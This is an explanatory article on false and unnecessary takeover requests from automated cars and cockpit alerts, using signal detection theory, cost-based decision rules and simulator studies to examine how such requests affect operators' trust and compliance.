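# False and unnecessary takeover requests and their effects on operator trust and compliance

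## What a takeover request is and how it can be wrong

A takeover request is a signal from an automated system for a person to resume control. Self-driving cars issue them to drivers, autopilots to pilots, and robots to their supervisors. The operator is whoever may have to take over. These requests are needed because the automation cannot handle every situation. Some requests turn out to be unnecessary, and an operator who has answered a few of those may answer the next one late or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, a name that goes back to experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes it as longer reaction times and a weaker tendency to respond to alarms.

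### A driver reading on the motorway

A driver on a motorway has switched on the automation and is reading a novel on the car's central screen. The car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving such cars, allows the automation to work at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic.

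Whether the driver may read depends on the level of automation. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the distinction that matters for takeover requests is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, but the driver has to watch the road, react to what appears on it and supervise the system. At Level 3, which SAE calls conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within the conditions it was designed for. The driver only has to be "receptive" to requests to intervene and to "respond appropriately", in the SAE wording that *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) reproduces.

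Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the driver of a Level 2 car stays responsible and must monitor the road and the system at all times. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage. Reading a novel at the wheel is therefore misuse in a Level 2 car but roughly what the makers intended in a Level 3 car, so a Level 3 driver may know nothing about the road ahead when a takeover request arrives.

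Few people can buy a car with this arrangement at the moment. In the German trade press, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW were leaving Level 3 for now. BMW left it off the facelifted 7 Series because of low demand, though development continues (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Volkswagen, by contrast, has a test permit in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Because so few of these cars are on the road, evidence on how drivers treat takeover requests comes largely from simulators.

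Regulation 157 calls the request a "transition demand" and lists what can trigger it. Some triggers are known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. Others arise during the drive, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. A system fault is also a trigger, as is the driver unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

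Once the request starts, the car must suspend any on-board display that the driver was using for something other than driving, such as reading a novel. The car keeps driving and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre can start no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, unless the car has a severe failure, when it may start at once. SAE's levels have nothing comparable, and *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) lists the question of what should happen when a Level 3 driver does not respond as one of the levels' well-known problems.

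### Four outcomes

A request can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The driver was needed | The driver was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **The car issued a request** | True request: a truck has shed its load across the lane, and the car calls the driver back. | False request: the car's sensors register a shadow as an obstacle, and the car calls the driver back to an empty road. |
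| **The car stayed silent** | Miss: the lane markings run out, the system fails to register it, and the car drifts while the driver reads. | Correct silence: traffic flows normally and the driver reads on. |

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, built both kinds of error into a simulated Level 3 drive. False alarms were requests about hazards that did not exist, and misses were real hazards that the system failed to identify. The hazards were deer ahead, a cyclist crossing, a bus stopping suddenly, and a police car on the shoulder.

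Drivers can notice a false request more easily than a miss. A false request is loud, and a driver who looks up at an empty road will probably recognise the error within seconds. A miss produces no alert, so a driver absorbed in a novel may not find out about it until the car hits the rumble strip or crashes.

### False requests and unnecessary ones

The categories in the table are not sharply separated. A request is unnecessary if the system issued it as designed, for a reason the driver could see or understand, but no intervention proved to be needed. For example, a car might detect a roadworks sign and ask the driver to take over, as its makers intended. The driver takes the wheel, reaches the site and finds the cones stacked on the verge and every lane open. A request is false if a detection error caused it, nothing called for human control, and the driver has no way of telling why it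 was issued, as with the shadow in the table.

*Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) makes a similar distinction for a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A false positive is an alert after which the condition set in the system's rule is never met. An unnecessary alert is correct by that rule, but the pedestrian is never in danger. An engineer who scores requests against the rule would therefore count the request at the open roadworks as true, but the driver, who stopped reading for nothing, may well disagree. The cry-wolf effect depends on how many requests the driver considers needless, and an error rate calculated from the rule alone can understate that number.

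Some evidence suggests that drivers treat false and unnecessary alerts differently. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* summarises an experiment with 80 drivers in which false warnings made a warning system less effective and less acceptable. Drivers were more forgiving of an unnecessary alert when they could understand the reason for it.

Some cases are hard to classify. In-car alerts about an approaching ambulance rely on its most probable route, so if the crew turns off early, drivers further along get a warning about an ambulance that never reaches them. The system has worked as designed, but Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) call such an alert false in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*. That seems the better label if the driver's reaction is what matters, because the driver sees nothing that explains the alert.

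### Trust, compliance and reliance

Research on false requests has to distinguish what people feel about a machine from what they do with it, although everyday speech calls both "trust".

Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Ayoub and colleagues displayed the question "how much do you trust the AV?" every 25 seconds, with answers from 0 to 10. Compliance is taking the requested action when a signal sounds. Reliance is leaving the automation unchecked while no signal sounds. The driver with the novel relies on the car while reading undisturbed, and complies by taking the wheel when a request comes.

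In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on trust in automation, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) favoured defining compliance and reliance as observable behaviour, with no assumption about the feeling behind it. In the work they reviewed, operators who saw frequent misses checked the automation more often, so reliance fell, while a high rate of false alarms reduced compliance.

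A driver can distrust the car and still comply. Suppose the car has needlessly interrupted a driver's reading four times this week, and the driver now rates their trust in it at three out of ten. The driver still takes the wheel promptly at the fifth request, because the car would otherwise stop on the motorway. Another driver who trusts the car completely might finish the paragraph first, sure that the car will manage. Drnec and colleagues found similar mismatches between trust and behaviour in the literature. Some people reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work manually, while others reported low trust but relied on poor automation anyway, particularly when they were busy.

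Trust ratings alone therefore cannot confirm or rule out a cry-wolf effect. Ratings of "the AV" as a whole are also ambiguous, because a driver may trust the car's steering but have little trust in its takeover requests, and a single number cannot show which kind of trust changed.

### What counts as complying

Compliance comes in degrees. The weakest sign is a glance up from a novel at the road or the dashboard. Stronger signs are, in order, hands on the wheel, a foot on the brake, and a full takeover, in which the driver switches the automation off and drives. Under Regulation 157, pressing the brake without holding the steering wheel does not switch the automation off. Researchers can also time how long any of these responses takes. Others measure the consequence instead, as Weibull and colleagues did when they calculated how many seconds an ambulance lost behind a driver who had not moved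 over.

Whether a study finds that false requests reduce compliance can depend on how it measures compliance. After several false requests, a driver might still look up at once but study the road for a few seconds before taking the wheel. Response time would show a drop in compliance that glances would not. Such a delay is realistic, since Drnec and colleagues report that when false alarms are frequent, people spend time and attention verifying an alarm before they choose a response. A study that reports only average response time could still miss the worst cases, because drivers who never respond have no response time to average.

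### Why a request is more than an alarm

A takeover request comes with a change in who is in control, and that change may go ahead whether or not the operator agrees. A smoke detector, by contrast, only signals a possible hazard, so someone who correctly judges that burnt toast set it off can ignore it with no consequence beyond the noise.

In the simulator that Ayoub and colleagues used, a voice said "Takeover" and the automated mode switched off by itself. Drivers could not usefully refuse the request, even if they were certain it was false, because nobody would then be driving the car. The only fallback was an emergency stop warning after a time limit.

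Regulation 157 is gentler, because the car keeps driving during the request. But the request can end only when the driver switches the automation off or the car starts its stopping manoeuvre. Read literally, this means that a car cannot withdraw the request and carry on, even if its sensor error clears after two seconds. A driver who waits out a false request will stop on the motorway, in the middle of a lane if the car cannot change lanes by itself, and cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine.

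Results from ordinary alarms may not carry over to takeover requests, because drivers probably won't often refuse outright when refusing means stopping on a motorway, even if they have a low opinion of the requests. A cry-wolf effect, if there is one, should show up more in slow or careless takeovers than in refusals.

A false request also makes the operator do unnecessary work. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment at TU Delft, illustrates how much work a takeover can involve. Participants travelled at 100 km/h under automation while doing an n-back task, a memory exercise in which one compares each new item with an earlier one. After 30 to 60 seconds, they received a takeover request. They had to stop the task, take over, settle the car in the right-hand lane, and hand control back when they judged it safe. They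 did this nine times. A false request may also add risk, because it gives control of a car at motorway speed to someone who was reading a moment ago.

### Does one needless request weaken the next response?

A needless request may make the operator slower or less willing to answer the next one. Weibull and colleagues tested a similar effect in a simulator with 80 drivers, who each received three ambulance alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the ambulance for 8.45 seconds at their next, true alert. Drivers whose first alert was true held it up for 1.58 seconds. Lack of practice cannot explain the gap, since the slower group had already received one alert. The order no longer made a significant difference by the final alert, when every driver had experienced one true and one false alert. These alerts were warnings rather than takeover requests, so the drivers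 had control of the car throughout, and ignoring an alert put them in no obvious danger.

Ayoub and colleagues tested takeover requests and found that false ones had little effect on drivers' trust. When four of eight requests were false, the average trust rating was 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.0 when all eight were true, and the difference was not statistically significant. With misses, the average was 5.6. The experimenters had told drivers in the false-alarm group to expect false alarms, which may have reduced the effect, and trust ratings don't measure whether drivers reached for the wheel more slowly. Findings on collision warnings are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which compliance fell as false alarms increased, and others in which it stayed about the same.

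The size of the effect matters because designers choose how readily a system requests a takeover. If a needless request does little harm to the driver's next response, they can have the system issue requests on slight evidence, accepting many false requests to reduce misses. If the harm is large, a more sensitive system could leave the driver less prepared for a necessary request. Whether the added sensitivity is useful then depends largely on the positive predictive value, the share of requests that are true.

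## Why false requests are common and when ignoring them is reasonable

Most of a system's takeover requests can be false even when its detector is very good, because situations that need the driver are rare. Signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides a way to calculate how many will be false.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the car on the motorway combines its camera and radar readings into a single score that measures how strongly they suggest a blocked lane. Fallen cargo usually produces a high score and a shadow a low one, but a hard-edged shadow may score higher than a flat sheet of plywood. On a graph, the scores from harmless cases form a bell-shaped curve, and the scores from cases that need the driver form a second curve further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the same score could come from either kind.

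The engineers choose a trigger threshold, and the car issues a request whenever the score exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of cases requiring the driver in which the car issues a request, and the rest of those cases are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the car issues a request.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, the radiologist finds 95 of the cancers but alarms 50 of the healthy women.

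Discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the curves are normal and equally wide, it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A detector with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645), or about 3.3. Better sensors or software can increase d′, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

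### Why engineers set the threshold low

Engineers tend to set the threshold for takeover requests low because a missed request at motorway speed can kill someone, while a false one mostly interrupts what the driver is doing. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and gives it as the reason for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces.

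Engineers can also put a price on each error. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of treating an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm. The best threshold then depends on these prices and on the base rate, the share of cases that need the driver. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the formula, which in simplified form is:

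β = (1 − base rate) / base rate × cost of a false request / cost of a miss

β (beta) tells the engineers where to put the threshold. It is the number of times more likely a score at that point is to come from a case that needs the driver than from a harmless one. Suppose that 1 case in 200 needs the driver. If both errors were equally bad, β would be 199, and the car should stay silent on all but overwhelming evidence. If a miss were 50 times as bad, β would be about 4, and much weaker evidence would justify a request.

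The detector with rates of 0.95 and 0.05 has its threshold halfway between the two peaks, where β is 1. At this base rate, that setting is best only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false request. Every threshold implies a ratio of this kind, even if the engineers haven't calculated it.

Takeover requests also have to come early, which makes errors more likely. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond, so the car often has to predict a problem before it is certain. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same difficulty with collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but it is more often unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the hazard may clear in the meantime. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With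 a Cockpit Display*, also point out that looking further ahead makes the future paths of two aircraft less certain, so the detector is less able to tell real conflicts from false ones.

### How a good detector can be wrong nine times out of ten

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of requests that are true:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

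The share of requests that are true is the share of all cases that produce a true request, divided by the share that produce any request, true or false. With a base rate of 1 in 200, a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, this gives 0.00475 / (0.00475 + 0.04975), or about 9%.

Most requests are false even though the detector is right 95% of the time, because harmless cases are 199 times as common as cases that need the driver. Of 20,000 cases, 100 need the driver, and the car issues a request in 95 of them. The other 19,900 are harmless, and the car issues a request in 5% of those, which is 995. The driver therefore receives 1,090 requests, of which 95, or about 9%, are true. The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that produce a request, not the share of requests that are false.

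If the engineers raised the threshold until half of the requests were true, the same detector's hit rate would fall to about 0.73.

| Per 20,000 cases | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True requests | 95 | 73 |
| Misses | 5 | 27 |
| False requests | 995 | 73 |
| Correct silences | 18,905 | 19,827 |
| Share of requests that are true | 9% | 50% |

The higher threshold removes more than 900 false requests but adds 22 misses. To keep the hit rate at 0.95 and still have half of the requests be true, the engineers would need a better detector, with a d′ of about 4.2. Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that the positive predictive value of real warning systems is often low, even when the detector is very sensitive and the threshold is very strict.

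Experiments can hide this problem, because hazards are often far more common in them than on the road. In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots used a display that warned them of approaching aircraft. Of the 80 aircraft in each condition, 46 were on course for a conflict. With a neutral threshold, the on-off version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alerts. With a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alerts, but the share of alerts that were true fell only from 78% to 72%. If 1 aircraft in 200 had been on course for a conflict, only about 1% of the alerts would have been true at either threshold.

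### Compliance and reliance should follow different numbers

The driver has to decide what to do when a request sounds and what to do while the car is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) analysed how an ideal operator would make each decision, using the example of a cockpit warning about ice in the carburettor. Compliance with a request should depend on the positive predictive value. Reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that neither behaviour should depend on the other's predictive value.

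When the car issues no request, it misses a needed takeover about once in 3,800 cases at the low threshold in the table and about once in 735 at the high threshold. The driver of the more sensitive car therefore has better reason to keep reading when there is no request, but also to doubt any particular request. A driver who watches the road more closely after a week of false requests may have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the low threshold that produces false requests also prevents misses.

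The conclusion is less clearly wrong if the driver doesn't know how good the detector is, because many false requests could come from a low threshold or from a poor detector that also misses a lot. Some experiments, including one in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), have found that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

### When responding is worth the cost

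A low positive predictive value isn't enough to make ignoring a request reasonable. Let p be the probability that the request is true, C the cost of responding, and L the loss that responding prevents if the request is true. A driver who responds pays C every time. A driver who ignores the request loses nothing if it is false and loses L if it is true, so the average loss is p × L. Responding is therefore better when p × L is greater than C, or:

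p > C / L

Suppose that taking over does 1 unit of harm, through the interruption and the small risk of the handover, and that ignoring a true request does 50. The cut-off is then 1/50, or 2%. With the low threshold, where about 9% of requests are true, ignoring a request does 4.4 units of harm on average and responding does 1. The driver should take over every time, even though most requests are false.

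When 9% of requests are true, ignoring them makes sense only if the harm from ignoring a true one is less than about 11 times the burden of responding to a request. This could be the case for a request about an approaching motorway exit, where ignoring a true one might lead to a ten-minute detour rather than a crash.

The rule so far assumes that ignoring a false request does no harm. Under Regulation 157, however, if the driver ignores a request, the car stops on the motorway whether or not the request was true. As long as such a stop is worse than a needless takeover, the driver should respond no matter how rarely the requests are true. Drivers of these cars would rarely, if ever, be right to refuse.

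Laboratory tasks can have a very different cut-off. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged faulty products. In the first experiment, the students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the cut-off was 50%. In three of the five groups, at most half of the alarms were true. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some of them, and 3 responded to almost all.

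The students who ignored the alarms showed a cry-wolf effect, but their choice was reasonable. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them scored the most points and left more time for a mental arithmetic task that also earned points. The same behaviour would be a serious mistake on a road where ignoring alarms is reasonable only if fewer than 2% of them are true. When an experiment finds a cry-wolf effect, it therefore helps to know what the participants stood to lose by ignoring an alarm.

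### What drivers think is at stake

The costs of 1 and 50 are illustrative, and drivers may weigh the outcomes differently. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people in China to rate decisions from −10 to 10, with the extremes standing for outcomes such as causing or preventing a death. Their model of takeover decisions combines these ratings with the accuracy of the car's advice, much as the cost rule does.

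One set of ratings was about avoiding another vehicle at a junction. When the car correctly advised the driver to avoid a collision, people rated following the advice at 5.57 and ignoring it at −3.96, a difference of 9.53 points. When there was nothing to avoid, they rated carrying on at 2.77 and avoiding anyway at 0.25, a difference of 2.52. These ratings imply a cut-off of 2.52 / (2.52 + 9.53), or about 21%, so a driver would be right to ignore advice that was correct 9% of the time. The denominator is a sum because here following the advice does harm only when the advice is wrong.

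The ratings probably understate how bad drivers consider a collision. On a scale that stops at 10, someone who gives a short delay a couple of points can't rate a crash as 50 times worse. Still, the ratings suggest that a driver could have a consistent reason for ignoring requests that an engineer would want answered.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely people followed the model, in a simulator where the car announced its accuracy beforehand and participants chose between two options with a key press. With unlimited time, participants scored 15% below the best possible score. With half a second to decide, the gap grew to 49%. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the car's advice more often in the collision task and choose the cautious option more often in the others. Hurried drivers may therefore be less likely to refuse a request than a calculation of the consequences would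 predict. However, the model uses a single figure for accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of false requests from that of misses.

### Looking before responding

A driver can often glance at the road before deciding. Suppose that a glance costs 0.1 units and always shows whether the request is true. With 9% of requests true, the average costs per request are:

- 4.4 units for ignoring every request
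- 1 unit for taking over every time
- 0.19 units for glancing and then taking over only if necessary

Under these assumptions, glancing is the best choice when between about 0.2% and 90% of requests are true. Taking over without looking is better above that range, and ignoring requests is better below it. A driver who looks up at every request but rarely takes over could therefore be behaving sensibly, although a study that counted only takeovers would record low compliance.

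The advantage of glancing first depends on how reliably the glance catches real hazards. If it misses one in ten, the average loss rises to 0.61 units. If it misses one in five, the loss is 1.04 units, and the driver would do slightly better to take over at once. A glance is much less useful when the hazard is hard to see, such as a failing sensor or black ice, or when the car switches its automation off at the moment of the request, as in Ayoub and colleagues' simulator.

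Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of checking in three further experiments. When participants could check whether an alarm was true, they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, but the pattern changed when participants had additional tasks.

After looking up, the driver can combine the request with what they see. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how an ideal operator would do this. The operator should accept weaker evidence of a hazard than usual when there is a request, and require stronger evidence when there is no request. People usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

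Combining an operator's judgment with a detector's often adds little. Meyer and Kuchar found that an operator and a detector that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the operator's d′ stays at 1 and the detector's is 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, so an operator who ignores the detector loses little. If the detector's d′ is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, and an operator who second-guesses it can easily do worse than the detector alone. These figures assume that the operator and the detector make errors independently. The benefit would be smaller in fog, which can obscure the view of both the driver and the camera.

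A driver who is reading a novel has almost no information about the road, so at first they have to rely on the takeover request. Their own judgement becomes useful only after they have watched the traffic long enough to understand it.

### Trust as a learned estimate

Drivers don't know the positive predictive value of their car's requests and have to estimate it from experience. One simple model treats trust in the requests as this estimate. The driver starts with an expectation, expressed as a number of imaginary past requests, and adds each real request to the count. (In statistical terms, this is Bayesian updating of a beta distribution.)

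Suppose a new owner expects 80% of requests to be true, about as firmly as if they had already seen eight true requests and two false ones. After four true and four false requests, the count is 12 true out of 18, and the estimate falls to 67%. If all eight had been true, it would have risen to 89%. An owner with no particular expectation, whose count starts at one true and one false request, would estimate 50% after the same four true and four false requests.

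The order of the requests affects the estimates along the way but not the final one. The first owner's estimate drops to 73% if the first request is false and rises to 82% if it is true. After one of each, the estimate is 75% in either order. Weibull and colleagues found a similar pattern with ambulance alerts, where the order mattered at first but made no significant difference once drivers had received one of each.

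The model fits the experiment by Ayoub and colleagues less well. Making half of the eight requests false lowered average trust by only 0.3 points out of 10, a much smaller gap than the one between 67% and 89%. Drivers may have had little to learn from the false requests because the experimenters had warned them about false alarms. The trust ratings also covered the whole car.

Manzey and colleagues provide some evidence that people can learn these proportions. Their participants practised with 100 outputs of the alarm system, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. Afterwards, their estimates of how often the system was right and wrong were usually close to the true figures. Learning this is harder for drivers on the road, who might receive only a few requests in a month and get no feedback on whether the car would have coped without them.

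We can combine the learned estimate with the cost rule to predict when a driver would stop responding. A driver who starts with no expectation and receives only false requests would need 49 in a row before their estimate fell below the 2% cut-off. With the 21% cut-off from Zhang and colleagues' ratings, three would be enough. If drivers stop responding after a few false requests, either they think little is at stake or something other than this calculation is influencing them.

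Each false request may add to the driver's annoyance, even when it hardly changes their estimate of whether the next one will be real. A busy operator may ignore a request that they would have checked at a quieter moment. The model also counts every request equally, but a single frightening error, such as a request that led to a near miss in heavy traffic, may stay in the driver's memory and outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

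The model also predicts whether the driver will respond but not how quickly. Wickens and Colcombe thought operators were more likely to check most alarms after a delay than to ignore them entirely. A pilot with several minutes before a possible conflict may even benefit from waiting, because the two aircraft's paths become clearer, but a driver with ten seconds has much less time to spare.

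## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and warnings

The cry-wolf effect got its name from experiments on fear. In Breznitz's basic procedure, the experimenter announced an electric shock, called it off, and later announced another to test how seriously people would take the second announcement. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023) summarize the resulting theory in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*. When a threat fails to appear after a warning, the warning system loses credibility, and people pay less attention to the next warning and do less to protect themselves.

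Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) has chapters on the pace of the warnings, the probability of the threat, protective action under time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm.

Someone waiting for a shock has only the announcement as evidence that it is coming, so if they stop believing the announcement, they have no reason to prepare. A driver who hears a warning can look at the road. Most of the later experiments also gave participants something to look at, and their usual response to false alarms was closer to checking the warnings than ignoring them.

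### False alarms can weaken reliance too

Dixon and colleagues compared false alarms with misses by giving participants an automated aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed anything, but only 56% of its alarms were true. The miss-prone aid never raised a false alarm, but only 56% of its silences were correct.

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance, while false alarms reduced both. The drop in reliance after false alarms is odd, because the aid that gave false alarms was always correct when it was silent. In Meyer's analysis, an ideal operator would have no reason to start checking during that silence, but participants did.

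One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people judge the whole system by them. A later experiment made the two errors equally easy to notice. Sixty undergraduates looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each grid, a red cue indicated that the 3 was there or a green cue that it wasn't, and after each decision the student saw whether they had been right.

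For two of the groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. In one of these groups, 95% of the red cues were also correct, and the students relied on the green cues. In the other, only 75% of the red cues were correct, and the green cues had no significant effect on how readily students answered "no target". False alarms had made these students disregard the green cues, which were the equivalent of an alarm staying silent. Two further groups differed in the quality of their green cues, but this did not significantly affect how far they complied with the red ones.

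This experiment tested whether each kind of error also affects the other kind of response. It didn't compare compliance at different rates of false alarms, so it can't show how large the cry-wolf effect is. Its results make noticeability a less convincing explanation of the spillover, at least in its simplest form. Another possible explanation is that people are more afraid of failing to act than of acting needlessly, so any sign of a poor system makes them start checking for problems when it is silent.

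An earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey fits that idea. When they cut the share of alarms that were true from 90% to 70%, compliance fell by about 25%. Reliance fell by about as much when they cut the share of silences that were correct from 98% to 93%.

If there were a spillover, the driver with the novel would glance at the road more often between requests after a few false ones. That would make the automation less useful, since it was meant to let the driver read. It could also make the next takeover safer, because the driver would already know something about the traffic.

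### Checking instead of ignoring

If people who have heard false alarms look before they act, they should respond more slowly but not necessarily less accurately. Wickens and Colcombe found roughly this, although responses slowed inconsistently.

In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, as a stand-in for flying the aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds on a traffic display in the corner of the screen, and the pilots clicked on any they expected to come within three miles of their own. The alerting system had a lower threshold in the second experiment, so it gave more false alerts and missed fewer conflicts.

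With the lower alert threshold, pilots took about a second longer to respond when the flying task was easy. They were also slower when the alert had a middle level for uncertain cases. Across all conditions, the difference in response time wasn't statistically significant. With a plain on-off alert, pilots responded faster to true alerts at the lower threshold, which suggests that compliance rose. Wickens and Colcombe still conclude that compliance fell overall, but they describe the cry-wolf effects as minor.

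Most alerts in the experiments were true at both thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect might be larger in systems where well under half of the alerts are true.

The pilots were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic with the lower threshold (d′ = 3.38) than with the neutral one (d′ = 1.89). The on-off alert's d′ was only about 1.3 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. Pilots who relied only on the alert would have done no better than it did, so they must have been looking at the traffic and deciding for themselves.

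Wickens and Colcombe think the slower responses account for part of the improvement, since a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. They don't explain the rest. Some of it might come from differences between the pilots, because each experiment used a different group of 12.

The pilots also flew better with the lower threshold, with about 11% less error on the joystick task. This was probably because the alert missed fewer conflicts, so they could go longer without checking the traffic display. That would favour a sensitive system, but Dixon and colleagues didn't find the same benefit.

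Checking is less useful when the evidence is poor. In the digit search, the grids were so blurred that students working without cues had a d′ of about 1. The weaker cues alone had a d′ of 1.93 and the stronger ones 3.03, but students using them reached only about 1.5 and 2.3, respectively. They would have scored higher by always following the cues, yet they kept overruling them even though they got feedback after every decision.

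False alarms may not be the only cause of this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", according to which operators do a task themselves whenever they have more confidence in their own ability than trust in the aid. An operator who overrates their own eyesight could then neglect a good alarm without having heard many false ones. Feedback evidently didn't fully correct this overconfidence in the digit search, although it should have done so by showing people how often they were wrong.

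Some people respond to alarms by a fixed rule instead of checking each one. Weibull and colleagues' 2026 article on ambulance alerts describes an experiment by Bliss and Dunn in which participants responded to alarms while doing a demanding main task. Participants generally responded more often when the alarms were more reliable, but some answered every alarm and one answered none. These participants said that a fixed rule left them the most attention for the main task. A group's average can therefore hide the few operators who have stopped responding altogether, who would matter most in a car.

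### When drivers can see the reason for a warning

In Breznitz's theory, a warning loses credibility because the threat fails to appear. The threat fails to appear after both false and unnecessary warnings, so the two should do the same harm. Lees and Lee (2007) tested this with collision warnings in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*.

Sixty-four people aged 20 to 35 drove a simulator through a built-up area at 35 mph (56 km/h) for about 27 minutes. Each driver faced 17 events. Twelve looked threatening but needed no response, such as an oversized vehicle that drifted into the driver's lane and back out. Four began the same way and then became dangerous. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out in front of the driver.

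There were four groups of 16 drivers:

- The first had an accurate system, which gave a warning only for the five dangerous events.
- The second also heard a warning at each of the 12 harmless events, where they could see what had set it off. Lees and Lee call these extra warnings unnecessary.
- The third heard 12 extra warnings too, but 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so that they seemed random. These were the false warnings.
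- The fourth had no warning system.

In both the second and the third group, only 29% of the warnings were true, so the two systems were equally bad by error count.

The drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary warnings and slowed by an average of 12 km/h. They braked for 35% of the false ones and slowed by less than 1 km/h. A vehicle drifting into the lane is a reason to brake with or without a warning, so much of this difference is unrelated to trust. The small loss of speed after false warnings suggests that drivers who reacted mostly touched the brake, saw an empty road and carried on.

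All three systems gave a true warning in the four events that slowly became dangerous, so these events are a better test of the cry-wolf effect. Drivers who had heard false warnings slowed less and swerved more often than drivers with the accurate system. Drivers who had heard unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group, including drivers with the accurate system.

Unnecessary warnings may have helped by giving drivers practice. Each one paired the sound with an event such as a car edging out of a side road, which was also how the dangerous events began. Drivers with the accurate system had far fewer chances to learn what the sound meant. If so, the benefit may not extend to every unnecessary takeover request. For example, taking over at several open roadworks gives a driver little practice for a load falling off a truck.

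*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several other experiments in which unnecessary warnings did less harm, including one by Naujoks and colleagues (2016). So Breznitz's theory fits the results for false warnings in these experiments, but it seems to overestimate the harm from warnings that drivers can explain.

In Lees and Lee's experiment, trust followed the same pattern as braking. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with false warnings.

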